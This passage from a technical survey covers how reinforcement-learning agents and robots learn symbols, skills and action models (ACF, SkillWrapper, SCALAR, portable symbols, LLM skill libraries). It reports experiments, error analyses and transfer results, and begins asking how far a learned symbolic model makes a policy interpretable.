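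The table below compares seven systems. One of them is NEXUS, which plays video games using readable rules that choose among neural skills (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*). In the table, "given" means people supplied the part, "learned" means the agent acquired it from its own experience, and "pretrained" means it came from a model trained earlier on other data.

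| System | Sensory input | Symbols | Skills | Action models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDRL | raw images | given | learned | given |
| SORL | raw images | given | learned | learned |
| Skills-to-symbols (Konidaris and colleagues) | given variables; on the robot, compressed sensor data | learned | given | learned |
| CHiRP | given variables | learned | learned | learned |
| Abstract subgoal discovery | raw images, with features from a contour detector or a pretrained model | learned | learned | none |
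| SkillWrapper | raw images | pretrained | given | learned |
| NEXUS | given list of objects | given, with conditions that a pretrained model can write | learned, with rewards from a pretrained model | none |

No system learns everything. CHiRP learns the items in the last three columns, but the person who picks its variables has already done much of the work of choosing its symbols.

Bagaria and colleagues point out that earlier symbolic planning systems were given predicates, skills or both, whereas their agent learns both from images. The claim is fair, but in some tests the agent relied on a pretrained segmentation model, a network that divides an image into separate objects.

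Some of the help does not fit any column. For instance, SkillWrapper also needs each object's type and a signal after every attempt that shows whether the skill succeeded.

### Separating variables by acting on them

Both CHiRP and the PDDL construction by Konidaris and colleagues need a state made up of separate variables. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, try to recover such variables from images. Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Someone who flips only the power switch and compares the result with doing nothing can see which property that switch controls.

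Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), makes this comparison for every action. Let x be the current image, x′ the next one, a an action and a₀ the action of doing nothing. Suppose that the hidden state s consists of several variables and that a affects only one of them, sⱼ. Then

P(x′ | x, a) / P(x′ | x, a₀) = P(s′ⱼ | s, a) / P(s′ⱼ | s, a₀).

The other variables behave the same way with or without the action, so their probabilities cancel, as does the term that converts between images and hidden variables. The remaining terms depend on the next value of sⱼ but not on that of any other variable. ACF trains a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, and trains classifiers to identify from these numbers which action caused a change. This should lead the network to store each controllable variable in a separate number.

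Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the numbers match the true variables, apart from their order and scale, if each action's effect shows up in only one number and a few other conditions hold. However, they only conjecture that training leads to such a solution.

The tests of ACF used images from the taxi problem, a building with four rooms, and DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. One score measures how well each learned number predicts the variable it should match (1 is best). The other measures how much information about that variable ends up in the wrong numbers (0 is best). ACF did better than the comparison methods, but in DoorKey it scored only 0.565 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second.

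In DoorKey, ACF failed to identify the door's vertical position, which the agent needs to know to open the door. This is partly because no action moves the door, so ACF has nothing to compare. Oddi and colleagues had a similar gap with their light bulbs, where the vocabulary had no symbol for a condition the robot could not bring about.

ACF also doesn't produce symbols, so another method would have to divide a variable such as the door's angle into "open" and "closed" and then learn action models. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues measured only how well the variables match, so it is unclear whether a planner could work with variables as imprecise as those in DoorKey.

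### Inventing a predicate when a prediction fails

SkillWrapper starts with skills but no predicates or action models. It gets its predicates from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on text and images. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5. The program repeats these steps:

1. *Choose what to try.* GPT-5 suggests several sequences of skills. The program prefers sequences in which it expects a good mix of successes and failures, and in which skills follow each other in orders it has rarely tried.
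2. *Run the sequence.* The robot stores an image before and after each skill and records whether the skill succeeded.
3. *Look for a contradiction.* The program searches for a success and a failure of the same skill that look alike in the current symbols. Either the action models predicted that both would succeed, or both attempts changed the symbols in the same way.
4. *Ask for a predicate.* GPT-5 receives the two cases and proposes a predicate that would tell them apart.
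5. *Score the candidate.* The program relearns the action models with the new predicate and checks them against all the attempts so far. It keeps the predicate if the models fit a large enough share of them.
6. *Relearn the action models* with the predicates that passed.

There are no predicates at the start, so all states look the same, and one success and one failure of any skill are enough for a contradiction. Suppose the robot picks up a mug and then fails to pick up a sponge because it is still holding the mug. GPT-5 might propose *gripper_empty*, which explains both attempts. The predicate "the object is a mug" would also explain them, but it would score badly once the robot had picked up a sponge with an empty gripper. The program therefore scores candidates on all the data and uses the contradictory pair only to prompt a suggestion.

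GPT-5 also serves as the labelling function. For each image, it uses a predicate's name to label the predicate true or false for the given objects.

To learn action models, the program groups successful attempts that changed the symbols in the same way. It replaces the particular objects with slots and keeps only the preconditions that all attempts in the group share. In an example by Yang and colleagues, a robot picks up a bottle from a table and later an apple, while a banana stays on the table. The program learns a single action model for picking up an object from a table, which leaves out the banana. SORL would have learned separate models for the bottle and the apple, and both would have included the banana.

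Yang and colleagues prove that once the program has resolved every contradiction, its model agrees with every recorded attempt. They also prove that the error on new attempts shrinks towards zero as the robot collects more data, assuming GPT-5 labels every image correctly.

They tested SkillWrapper in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen with six objects and five skills. There were 20 easy problems with solutions of up to 7 steps, 20 hard ones with up to 15 steps, and 10 impossible ones that a good model should reject. These are averages over five runs:

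| Method | Easy solved | Hard solved | Impossible rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicates and action models written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| the simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without the preferences in step 1 | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 inventing predicates in batches, without steps 3 to 5 | 23% | 2% | 63% |
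| a foundation model choosing each action, without a planner | 46% | 14% | 20% |

Random exploration got a perfect score on the impossible problems only because its model was too incomplete to find a plan for almost anything.

The result for the simulator's own predicates is surprising because this version always had the correct truth value for each one. People had designed these predicates to describe every state of the kitchen, but they did not include one for an object with nothing on top of it, so the planner tried to take things from the bottom of a stack.

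On a real robot arm with five skills, SkillWrapper learned in three small environments and solved 77% of the problems there, compared with 67% for the expert's model. With five problems and three runs, the difference is only one or two problems. In a larger environment that combined all the objects, SkillWrapper needed an average of 4.0 attempts at a plan per problem, and the expert's model needed 5.3. A two-armed robot learned to open a jar and spread peanut butter on bread. On this robot, SkillWrapper did better than all the methods it was compared with after five rounds of learning.

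Adding predicates can make a learned model worse. In the kitchen, SkillWrapper sometimes added a predicate for whether an item was on the cutting board. This split the data into groups so small that accidental preconditions remained.

### Correcting a language model's rules through play

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the action models. The language model reads a game's manual and proposes skills with their preconditions and effects. For example, making a stone pickaxe might require two pieces of wood, three stones and a table nearby. It also writes short programs that reward the agent for progress and end the skill when it succeeds.

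SCALAR then discards skills that duplicate others or that the agent could never start. Reinforcement learning trains the rest one by one, and a planner uses the finished skills to bring the agent to where the next one can start. After the first few successes, the language model corrects its rules by comparing them with recordings of what happened.

The recordings have to cover the whole attempt. Suppose a pickaxe needs three pieces of iron, but the rules say two. The agent will usually fail, but sometimes it will find a third piece along the way and succeed. Someone who saw only the beginning and end of that attempt would conclude that two pieces were enough.

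The test environments were Craftax, a survival game with elements of Minecraft, and a simpler version called Craftax-Classic. To collect a diamond in the simpler game, the language model first proposed 12 skills, of which 8 passed the checks. It assumed that the agent would need 19 pieces of wood, 11 stones and 3 pieces of iron. The corrections reduced this to 9, 5 and 1. After a billion frames of play, the success rates were:

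| Goal | SCALAR | Without saved game states | Also without corrections | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect a diamond (Classic) | 88% | 88% | 67% | 47% |
| eat a plant (Classic) | 92% | 91% | 0% | 55% |
| enter the dungeon | 58% | 59% | 23% | 97% |
| enter the Gnomish Mines | 9% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The corrections mattered most for eating a plant. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent has to sleep, eat and drink in the meantime. The manual does not mention this, so the language model could learn it only from successful attempts.

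SCALAR did worse than the other agents at entering the dungeon. Its plan did not require fighting, so the agent never practised it. The other agents got rewards for every achievement, learned to fight along the way, and survived more often.

Most of the gain in the Gnomish Mines came from saved game states, which let the agent practise a late skill without replaying everything before it. A real robot can't reload a saved state. However, a version of SCALAR that used a network with memory reached 8% without saved states.

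Every agent in the comparison received a symbolic description of the game, including the inventory and a map of the surroundings. The language model used this predefined vocabulary rather than inventing its own. For example, it could write "has two pieces of wood" because the game already tracked the amount of wood. Zabounidis and colleagues list the predefined vocabulary as a limitation.

### Keeping the useful symbols

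A program that can generate many candidate symbols needs a way to choose among them. Keller and colleagues do this without a pretrained model or reinforcement learning. Their program watches demonstrations by a simulated robot arm and notes the positions of objects relative to each other when they are not moving. If a cup is often in roughly the same position relative to a tray, that position becomes a candidate predicate. The program then looks for the set of predicates that maximises

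(number of symbolic states along the demonstrations) − α · (number of action models).

The first term favours predicates that divide the demonstrations into short stretches, because short skills are easier to learn. The second term penalises predicates that fit only a few demonstrations. If α is 10, a predicate that adds one stretch to each of 100 demonstrations and requires two more action models raises the first term by 100 and the penalty by 20. A predicate that adds one stretch to only one demonstration and requires one more action model raises them by 1 and 10.

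The planner must also not find a plan shorter than the demonstration. In one task, the robot puts painted blocks in a box with a lid. Without a predicate for whether the lid is open, the planner would skip opening it, and the shorter plan would reveal that a predicate was missing.

Once it has the predicates and action models, the program trains a neural skill for each action model by imitation. With 300 demonstrations, the method had a high success rate in all three simulated tasks, including with new goals and more objects. A version that used a neural network to choose the next skill failed with new goals and with more objects. The learned predicates have no names, so Keller and colleagues named each one themselves after overlaying images of the states in which it was true.

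Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose a different criterion, representational empowerment. In general terms, it measures how many different future models an agent can reliably reach by editing its current one. This is too hard to compute when a language model can keep proposing new predicates and action models, so they use an approximate score for each candidate σ:

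V(σ) = q · Σ [p(g | M + σ) − p(g | M)] − λc.

Here q is the estimated chance that the candidate is valid, and p is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches goal g with its model M. The sum covers sampled goals that the agent cannot yet reach but might reach with σ. The last term penalizes enlarging the library. For example, if a candidate with q = 0.9 raises the success rate on each of two such goals from 0 to 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2, its score is 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.24. A candidate that doesn't raise the success rate on any of these goals scores −0.2, even if it works perfectly.

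Dai and colleagues tested this in two families of grid worlds. The program kept general action models such as *acquire_key_then_proceed* and discarded *pickup_object_at_position_4_2*. In environments it had not seen during training, it succeeded 47% of the time in one family and 48% in the other. A version that kept every reliable candidate succeeded 3% and 6% of the time. Both versions used the same language model, so the difference came from the selection. They did only three runs and call the evidence preliminary.

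They also gave 70 people a cause-and-effect puzzle that let them observe flasks at three levels of detail. People chose the medium level most often, in 43% of cases, and moved towards it over time. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than a criterion based on how much information each observation provides.

### How labelling errors turn into false action models

Even a good vocabulary is of little use if the labelling function often assigns the wrong symbols. With four places and one key, the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 4 × 2 = 8 symbolic states, ignoring moments when the player is between places. Each state can change into any of the other seven, giving 8 × 7 = 56 possible transitions. SORL's eleven action models describe eleven of them.

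Now suppose that each of the five labels is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. All five are right with probability

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951,

so the program misreads about 5% of states. It takes about 70 decisions to reach the key, and the symbols should change only three times along the way. If the program labels the screen after every decision, it will misread three or four of the 70 screens. Most of these errors produce two false changes, one when the error appears and another when it disappears. The agent would therefore see about seven false changes and only three real ones.

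Some false changes are easy to catch. If the player appears to be in two places at once, the program can discard the state. But if the key label is wrong while the player is at the right ladder, the key seems to vanish. This is one of the 56 possible transitions, so a check for impossible states would not catch it, and SORL would record it as an action model.

It would then train an option to make the key vanish at the right ladder, and the option could succeed by doing nothing. Over 300 screens, the chance of at least one wrong key label is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If options are allowed to run for 300 screens, standing still would reach SORL's threshold for a finished skill. The action models would then contain a route to the door that skips the key, and they would predict a reward of 300 that the agent would never receive.

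If the errors are independent, a majority vote over three screens lowers the error rate of each label from 1% to about 0.03% and the share of misread states to about 0.15%. But real errors tend to repeat. On the single robot arm, SkillWrapper's labels were 86.7% accurate on average. Four of the six predicates were always right, while *gripper_empty* and *holding* were right only 60% of the time. The main cause was a sponge, possibly because its colour was too close to the background. A vote over several images of the same scene would probably give the same wrong label.

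These two predicates caused all the planning failures in that experiment. The two-armed robot's labels were 98.5% accurate on average, but most of its failures came from one predicate, whether the knife had peanut butter on it, which the robot labeled correctly 88% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that a single wrong label can make a plan fail. Average label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot can plan with them.

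SkillWrapper reduces the damage during learning by dropping action models based on very few attempts. This removes many accidental errors, but it can also remove models of rare but real events, such as the return of the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Whether a pretrained model only moves the hand-written knowledge

One could object that systems such as SkillWrapper and SCALAR still rely on hand-written knowledge, and that the robot has discovered very little. People used to write down that a robot needs an empty gripper to pick something up. Now a foundation model supplies this idea, having learned it from text and images that people made.

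Some evidence supports this. The foundation model that chose actions without a planner did unexpectedly well in the peanut butter task, and Yang and colleagues suspect that its training data included similar scenes. The SCALAR experiments also used a game that borrows from Minecraft, which people have written a great deal about.

The best defence of using a pretrained model is that its suggestions are kept only if they prove correct in the environment. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this by changing the game's recipes to ones the language model could not have learned in advance. When a crafting table required one more piece of wood, SCALAR's success rate at collecting diamonds fell from 88% to under 1% because its rules were now wrong. Once it could correct them from its own attempts, the rate recovered to 87%. When an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, corrections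 raised the rate from 5% to 86%.

SkillWrapper provides similar evidence. GPT-5 invented the predicates in both the full version and the batch version, but the batch version lacked the search for contradictions and the scoring, and the robot solved only 2% of the hard problems instead of 40%. An expert has to write new predicates for every environment, whereas the same foundation model worked in a simulated kitchen and on two different robots. All the experiments together took about 9,300 calls to GPT-5 and cost $97.

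This reply works for the rules but less well for the vocabulary, because testing in an environment can only rule out symbols that a person or program has already proposed. In one of the grid worlds used by Dai and colleagues, the agent had to put one object next to another and do the same with a second pair. The language model had proposed practice goals only about single objects or the agent itself, so a predicate for "next to" could never prove useful during practice. Every method succeeded less than 15% of the time on this task.

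It also works less well for the labels. If GPT-5 misreads the gripper in an image, the robot has no other source to check the label against. Yang and colleagues had to compare the labels with the images by hand to find the errors.

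## What can be transferred to a new task

Transfer means that an agent learns faster or performs better in a new task because of what it learned in earlier ones. Researchers use the word for very different situations. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) note in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that some papers change only the rewards, for example by moving the goal, while others change the layout, and still others slightly change how actions work, for example by altering the strength of a motor.

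### What changes and what the agent keeps

An office robot shows why these differences matter:

| What changes | Example | What the robot can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| start | it begins in another room | everything, but it has to plan again |
| goal | it has to deliver juice instead of coffee | everything, but it has to plan again |
| layout | the door is in a different wall | whatever does not depend on fixed positions |
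| objects | there are more doors, or a new type of cup | action models with slots for objects, and skills if the new objects handle like the old ones |
| dynamics | the doors are harder to push | perhaps only the symbols |

An agent can transfer option policies, action models and symbols to a new task. It can transfer policies alone, as Wayfarer did when it reused options from the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* in other rooms. But to use an action model, it also needs the model's symbols and an option that does what the model describes.

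The transfer tests described so far provide little evidence about the harder rows of the table. SORL's Office World test kept the same map and combined two old goals. CHiRP's streams of 20 tasks changed starts, goals, rewards and dynamics together, so the results don't show how well it handles each change separately.

### Measuring the benefit

Researchers usually compare an agent that has learned earlier tasks with one that starts from scratch. They look at the head start (performance before any practice in the new task), the speed of learning, and the final performance. These measures can disagree, as in this invented example:

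| | From scratch | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| success rate at the start | 0% | 40% |
| episodes needed to reach 80% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| final success rate | 95% | 90% |

The agent with transfer has a head start of 40 points and saves 6,000 episodes, but it ends up slightly worse, perhaps because its old skills keep it from finding the best route. Some papers report the area under the learning curve, which combines all three measures and can hide a lower final result.

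The earlier tasks also require training. If the agent spent 9,000 episodes on them and saves 6,000 on each new task, it has a net loss of 3,000 episodes after one new task and a net saving of 3,000 after two. Vereecken and colleagues leave the earlier training out of their comparisons, which is reasonable if the agent will reuse its skills many times.

### A door known by its coordinates

The symbols of Konidaris and colleagues are tied to one map if the low-level states they stand for include the robot's coordinates.

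Suppose a robot learns to open a door in a square room, 10 metres on each side. The door is in the middle of the north wall, and the robot can open it when x is between 4.5 and 5.5, y is between 9 and 10, and it is facing north. The symbol *at-door* names this set of states. In the next room, the door is in the east wall:

| Robot's position in the new room | *at-door* by coordinates | What is in front of the robot |
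|---|---|---|
| (5, 9.5), facing north | true | a blank wall |
| (9.5, 3), facing east | false | the door |

The planner would send the robot to a blank wall and would rule out opening the door when the robot is right in front of it. The symbol would fail even if the whole room had only moved a few metres across the map.

If the robot defines the symbol by what its sensors register, such as "a closed door straight ahead, less than a metre away", it can apply the symbol correctly in both rooms.

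*Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2020) turned this idea into a learning method. Besides the usual state, such as its coordinates, the agent has an egocentric observation, a description of its surroundings from its own viewpoint. It runs its options, records the observations before and after each one, and builds symbols and action models from them much as Konidaris and colleagues do. The method works only if some different states look the same to the agent, because otherwise nothing learned in one place would apply in another.

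### Why the agent also needs labels

The drawback is that a planner sometimes has to distinguish places that look the same. James and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a building with several corridors. Its sensors distinguish three types of place: a dead end, a junction by a wall, and a junction by a window. The option *Inward* takes the robot from a dead end along the corridor to a junction.

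The option always works the same way, but some corridors lead to a wall junction and others to a window junction. All the dead ends look alike, so the learned action model gives each type of junction a probability of 0.5.

Suppose a plan uses *Inward* and then an option that can start only at a wall junction. The model gives this plan a 50% chance of success, but the true probability from any particular dead end is either 1 or 0, so the planner underrates the plan at some dead ends and overrates it at others. The symbols are no longer Markov, because what happens next depends on which dead end the robot is in, and the symbols don't record that. The robot also can't tell whether it has reached its goal if the goal is one particular dead end.

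James and colleagues solve this by splitting each option a second time, according to where it leaves the robot on the current map. They give each part an arbitrary number, and the symbol *dead-end* becomes *dead-end(X)*, where X is one of these numbers. The agent then counts how often each number follows another. In their example, an anticlockwise move from place 5 ends at place 2.

An earlier workshop paper, *Learning to Plan with Portable Symbols* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2018), applies the same idea to a room with two doors. The option for going to a door produces the symbol *InFrontOfDoor(X)*, where X is 1 or 2. The agent can reuse the rule that going through a door takes it into a room, but it has to learn again in each building where doors 1 and 2 lead.

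James and colleagues (2020) prove that the portable preconditions and images, together with the labels, are enough to compute the probability of completing any plan. The agent still has to learn the labels and the links between them for each map, so it cannot plan through a building it has never explored.

### Learning ten levels in a row

James and colleagues tested the method in two environments. In Rod-and-Block, a rod slides along a track and can point up or down to get past blocks. In the Treasure Game, the agent perceives the items it carries and the type of picture element in each of the nine cells around it. Each environment had ten versions with different layouts.

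The agent tried options at random until its model was good enough to move on to the next version. To judge this, the researchers took 100 optimal plans, each two options long, and required the model to give them an average success probability of more than 0.75. In the 2019 preprint of the paper, James and colleagues report these approximate numbers of samples for each new version:

| | At first | Later |
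|---|---|---|
| Rod-and-Block | 600 | 330 after two versions |
| Treasure Game | 1,600 | 900 after four levels, 700 after seven |

An agent with coordinate-based symbols had to learn every version from scratch, so the total learning it needed grew in proportion to the number of versions. Portable symbols cut the learning needed for a new version by about half. The rest was still needed because the agent had to come across every relevant place at least once and was still exploring at random.

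The test for a good model was fairly easy, however. A full solution of the Treasure Game level used by Konidaris and colleagues takes 42 options, or 21 pairs. If the model gave every pair a probability of 0.75, it would predict that the whole plan works with probability

0.75²¹ ≈ 0.002.

A planner might still find the right plan with such a model, but its estimate of the plan's chance of success would be poor.

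People also supplied the options, which already worked in every version, so the experiment tests whether symbols and action models transfer, but not whether learned skills do. James and colleagues write that their symbols generalise to tasks with "different dynamics", but the versions differ in layout. Moving a block changes which coordinates the rod can reach, but the rod still stops whenever it hits a block.

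### Grouping objects by what skills do to them

Egocentric symbols don't represent objects separately, so the agent has to learn more of them as the number of objects grows. James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022), in *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning*, instead give the agent a separate description of each object, which can be a list of features or an image. The agent knows which description belongs to which object, but not what the objects are or which ones are alike.

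It first learns action models for individual objects and then groups the objects by how its skills affect them. In one of their examples, there are two identical doors and a block, and the agent can open doors:

| Object | Effect of opening door 1 | Effect of opening door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| door 1 | opens | none |
| door 2 | none | opens |
| block | none | none |

Both doors have the same two effects, "opens" and "none", so the program treats them as one type. It replaces the propositions *open1* and *open2* with a single predicate, *open(X)*. In Blocks World, a classic planning problem in which a hand stacks blocks, grouping objects this way reduced 30 action models to 6.

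The object types an agent learns depend on what it has tried. In a crafting game with 23 objects, the agent learned six types from 20 episodes of random play. One type, objects that could be picked up but not used for crafting, existed only because the agent had not yet seen those objects used for crafting. A planner could still use the model to find the best way to make a gold arrow, which takes 15 options.

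The hardest test was in Minecraft, where the agent had to get through five rooms, collect materials and make a clock. Each object was represented by a screen image, which the program compressed to 40 numbers. The shortest plan has 28 options and takes hundreds of elementary actions. One of the learned action models opens a door. Slightly shortened, and with readable names in place of the program's numbers, it looks like this:

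```
(:action toggle-door
  :parameters (?a - agent ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (sees-closed-door ?a) (closed ?d)
                     (= (id ?d) 1) (at-place-24))
  :effect (and (open ?d) (sees-open-door ?a)
               (not (closed ?d)) (not (sees-closed-door ?a))))
```

Everything here can be reused in another Minecraft task except the door's identity, *(= (id ?d) 1)*, and the place, *(at-place-24)*. Both are needed because all closed doors look the same. Without them, the planner could have the agent stand in front of one door and open another.

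James and colleagues ran the agent through five Minecraft tasks in which the objects and doors were in different positions, and repeated this 80 times with the tasks in random order. The more tasks the agent had seen, the fewer new action models it needed to learn and the fewer options it needed to try. Random exploration again set a lower limit on the number of options tried, because the agent had to find all the places and identities in each new task.

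Grouping objects by effects alone can also merge objects that a planner should treat differently. For example, a locked door and an unlocked door may count as one type because both end up open, even though only the locked one needs a key. James and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores preconditions and interactions between objects. If a particular key fits a particular door, the agent has to learn that pairing again in each task.

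### Describing a state by what would happen next

Vereecken and colleagues look for portable skills without using symbols or action models. They describe a state by the outcomes that would occur if the agent tried various short sequences of actions. Outcomes are recorded events that matter for reward, such as gaining a piece of wood or entering a new room. They did this work between 2018 and 2021 but posted the paper in April 2026.

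In a grid world with four moves, a state just south of a door might have the description (north: new room; east: nothing; south: nothing; west: nothing). A state south of another door, in another building, has the same description. With sequences of only one action, the agent can't detect a door two steps away. Longer sequences reveal more, but the description grows quickly. With five actions, five types of outcome and sequences of three actions, it has

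5³ × 3 × 5 = 1,875

numbers, and with sequences of four actions it has 12,500.

The length of the sequences used to describe states involves a trade-off. With short descriptions, many states in the new task match states from earlier tasks, so the agent can reuse its old behaviour almost everywhere, but it may treat states alike that call for different actions. Very detailed descriptions let the agent act well wherever it finds a match, but it finds few. Vereecken and colleagues prove versions of this trade-off and use options to reduce it. An option for walking up a corridor needs only local information, so a short description is enough, while a separate upper-level policy uses the full state to choose among options.

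One experiment used Craftworld, where an agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to make a hammer. For each of 100 tasks, the program extracted options from one solution to each of the other 99 tasks. All the agents with options learned faster than the one without. Sequences of three actions worked best, and sequences of four did worse, probably because the longer descriptions require more data.

The second test, Lightworld, has a series of rooms with keys, locks and doors. They compared their options with options that use a hand-made egocentric description of the distance to the nearest key, lock and door in each of four directions. Neither type of option helped in two-room tasks. In five-room tasks, their options worked best and were the only ones with a positive average return. In larger tasks, options learned in two-room tasks did almost as well as options learned in tasks of that larger size.

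These results depend on the strong assumption that the agent has an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every short action sequence, even in a task it has just entered. An agent in a new task usually doesn't know what its actions will do, and James and colleagues' agent has to find out by exploring. The oracle also makes the comparison with the hand-made description uneven, because the distances to keys and locks don't tell the agent what will happen when it acts. The experiments therefore support the description based on predictions if an agent can learn to make them, but they don't test whether it can.

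### Skill libraries of language-model agents

Recent agents built on large language models also store skills in symbolic form. *Lifting Traces to Logic* by Shao, Yin and colleagues (May 2026) presents NSI, which turns a few demonstrations into small programs with conditions and loops. For example, a skill for fetching an apple opens the fridge, checks for an apple inside, and looks elsewhere if there isn't one. If the skill fails, it reports which condition did not hold. The language model then plans a way around the problem, and NSI adds the plan to the skill as a new branch.

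In the crafting game TextCraft, NSI learned from three demonstrations of simple recipes and then succeeded 95.2% of the time at making items that require two to four levels of crafting. When Shao and colleagues turned off skill repair during the test, the success rate fell to 78.5%, below the 83.0% of an agent that used the same language model but stored no skills. NSI's advantage in this game therefore came from repairing its skills during the new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, NSI succeeded 93.5% of the time without repairs and 98.0% with them, compared with 85.8% for a standard agent without stored skills.

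*StateSkill-Agent* by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) stores a robot's skill as a state machine. Each state is a stage of the task, such as "grasp the cup", with instructions for that stage and a test for moving to the next. GPT-5.5 writes the state machines from recorded attempts. The language model chooses what to do next, and a separate pretrained network controls the robot's movements.

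These are the success rates in RoboCasa365, a kitchen simulation:

| Tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | with state machines | GPT-5.5 | with state machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single skills | 22.8% | 72.8% | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| familiar combinations | 11.3% | 37.5% | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| new combinations | 2.5% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 16.3% |

The skills helped everywhere, but new combinations remained hard even for GPT-5.5. An earlier system that also combines a language model with robot skills trailed this agent overall by 2.6 points when both used GPT-5.5 and by 16 points when both used the much smaller Qwen model, so the state machines seem to help a weaker model more.

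Wei and colleagues also moved skills from simulation to a real robot. They kept the structure of the state machines but adapted the parts that depend on the environment. Over five tasks with 20 trials each, the success rate rose from 60% to 76% with Qwen and from 75% to 86% with GPT-5.5. Similarly, in James and colleagues' work, the general rules carry over and the agent fills in the local details.

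### When the symbols match but the skill fails

Suppose a robot has learned an option that opens doors in one building 95% of the time. The doors there need a push of 30 newtons, and the option pushes with at most 40. The robot then moves to a second building, where the doors look the same but have stronger springs and need 60 newtons.

An action model can predict the wrong outcome in a new task even when every symbol matches. For example, the model may predict that a closed door will open when a robot standing at it pushes, but the door stays shut.

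A skill that works in one building may fail in another even if its action model is the same in both, because an action model describes what an option does in a particular environment. Copying the PDDL file to the second building does not make that description true there, so the robot has to measure the model's fidelity again, meaning how often the model correctly predicts what the option does. In the SCALAR experiments, for example, changing a single recipe made the agent fail almost every time until the program corrected its rules.

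The simplest way to detect the problem is to compare the predicted symbols with the observed ones after every option. A single failure could be bad luck, so the robot also needs to decide when to stop trusting the model. Suppose it thinks at first that there is a 1% chance that the doors in a new building are different, and that its option would work only 10% of the time on such doors. After n failures in a row, the odds that the doors are different are

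(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.90 / 0.05)ⁿ.

This gives a probability of about 15% after one failure, 77% after two and 98% after three, so it makes sense to try again once or twice and then revise the model.

This works only if the robot keeps separate records for the new building. Suppose it had 95 successes in 100 attempts in the old building and added the new attempts to that total. After three failures in the new building, its estimated success rate would still be 92%, and the estimate would fall below 50% only after 91 straight failures. Pooling data from all earlier tasks reduces the new data an agent needs to learn portable action models, but it can also make the agent slow to notice that one of them no longer holds.

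The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent and that the labels are right. If the camera misreads the new doors, the robot could open one and still record a failure. Driving forward a little, or measuring the force on its arm, would help the robot tell whether the door had stayed shut or the camera had misread it.

Wei and colleagues describe a robot that failed to grasp an object. Without a state machine, the agent proceeded as if the grasp had worked and went through the carry and release steps without the object. With a state machine, it detected the failure, tried again and succeeded. Trying again is the right response to a slip, but it would not help with the doors, because the option never pushes hard enough.

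Some differences in dynamics don't show up in the symbols right after an option ends. If the doors in the second building swing shut after five seconds, the option for opening them still succeeds, but a robot that fetches a cup before driving through will find the door closed. It should therefore check the preconditions of each option again just before starting it. A door might also take 12 seconds to open instead of the usual 4. The symbols would still be correct, and the robot could detect the change only by using a record of how long the option normally takes.

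In principle, the descriptions used by Vereecken and colleagues would distinguish the two types of door, because pushing a door leads to a new room in one building but not in the other. But without the oracle, the robot would have to push the new doors to find this out.

If the robot's motors can produce 60 newtons, it can retrain the option and keep the action model; otherwise, the planner has to look for a route without these doors. A model that is correct in both buildings needs a new predicate that separates the doors the robot can open from those it can't. SkillWrapper would try to add one, but it labels its predicates from images, which don't show a spring inside a door frame. It might use a visible clue instead, such as a "fire door" sign, but the predicate would then be wrong for a heavy door without a sign.

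## What a learned symbolic model reveals about a policy

Someone might read the robot's action model before letting the robot into an office, to find out what it will do there. If the model is wrong about stiff doors, it will mislead that person as well as the planner. How much they can learn from the model depends on what they want to know.

### Four questions about an agent

Suppose someone watches the player in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* walk away from the door. They could ask at least four questions:

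| Question | Example of an answer | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which skill comes next? | going to the left ladder | the plan |
| What will it bring about? | the player will be at the left ladder, with the key still in the room | the effects in the action model |
| Why did the agent choose it? | the player can pick up the key only from there | partly in the preconditions and rewards |
| How does its network produce the movements? | why the player jumps at one moment and not the next | not in the action model |

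Action models directly describe only the effects of skills. To predict the next skill, a reader also needs the current symbols, the goal and the rule for choosing among plans. The agent by Bagaria and colleagues chooses among its options at random, so even with perfect action models a reader could not predict which one it will run next.

It is sometimes easy to check why the planner chose a skill. If deleting the action model for reaching the left ladder leaves the planner unable to find a way to the key, the agent needed that step. But the planner can also include a skill because of SORL's exploration bonus, and a reader who sees only the total value of each action model would mistake this bonus for reward.

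### From "symbolic" to "interpretable"

Researchers often conclude that a policy is interpretable because the agent plans with symbols. The argument needs four premises:

1. The symbols mean what their names suggest.
2. The model has high fidelity.
3. The model is small enough to read.
4. The model covers what the reader cares about.

If all four hold, a reader can predict what matters to them about each skill, though not how the skill's network works.

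Names can mislead even when people wrote the definitions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a predicate *on(a, b)* for stacked blocks, which is true if block a is higher than block b and has the same horizontal position. In a tower of three blocks, the top block is therefore "on" the bottom one, although most people would take "on" to mean that the blocks touch.

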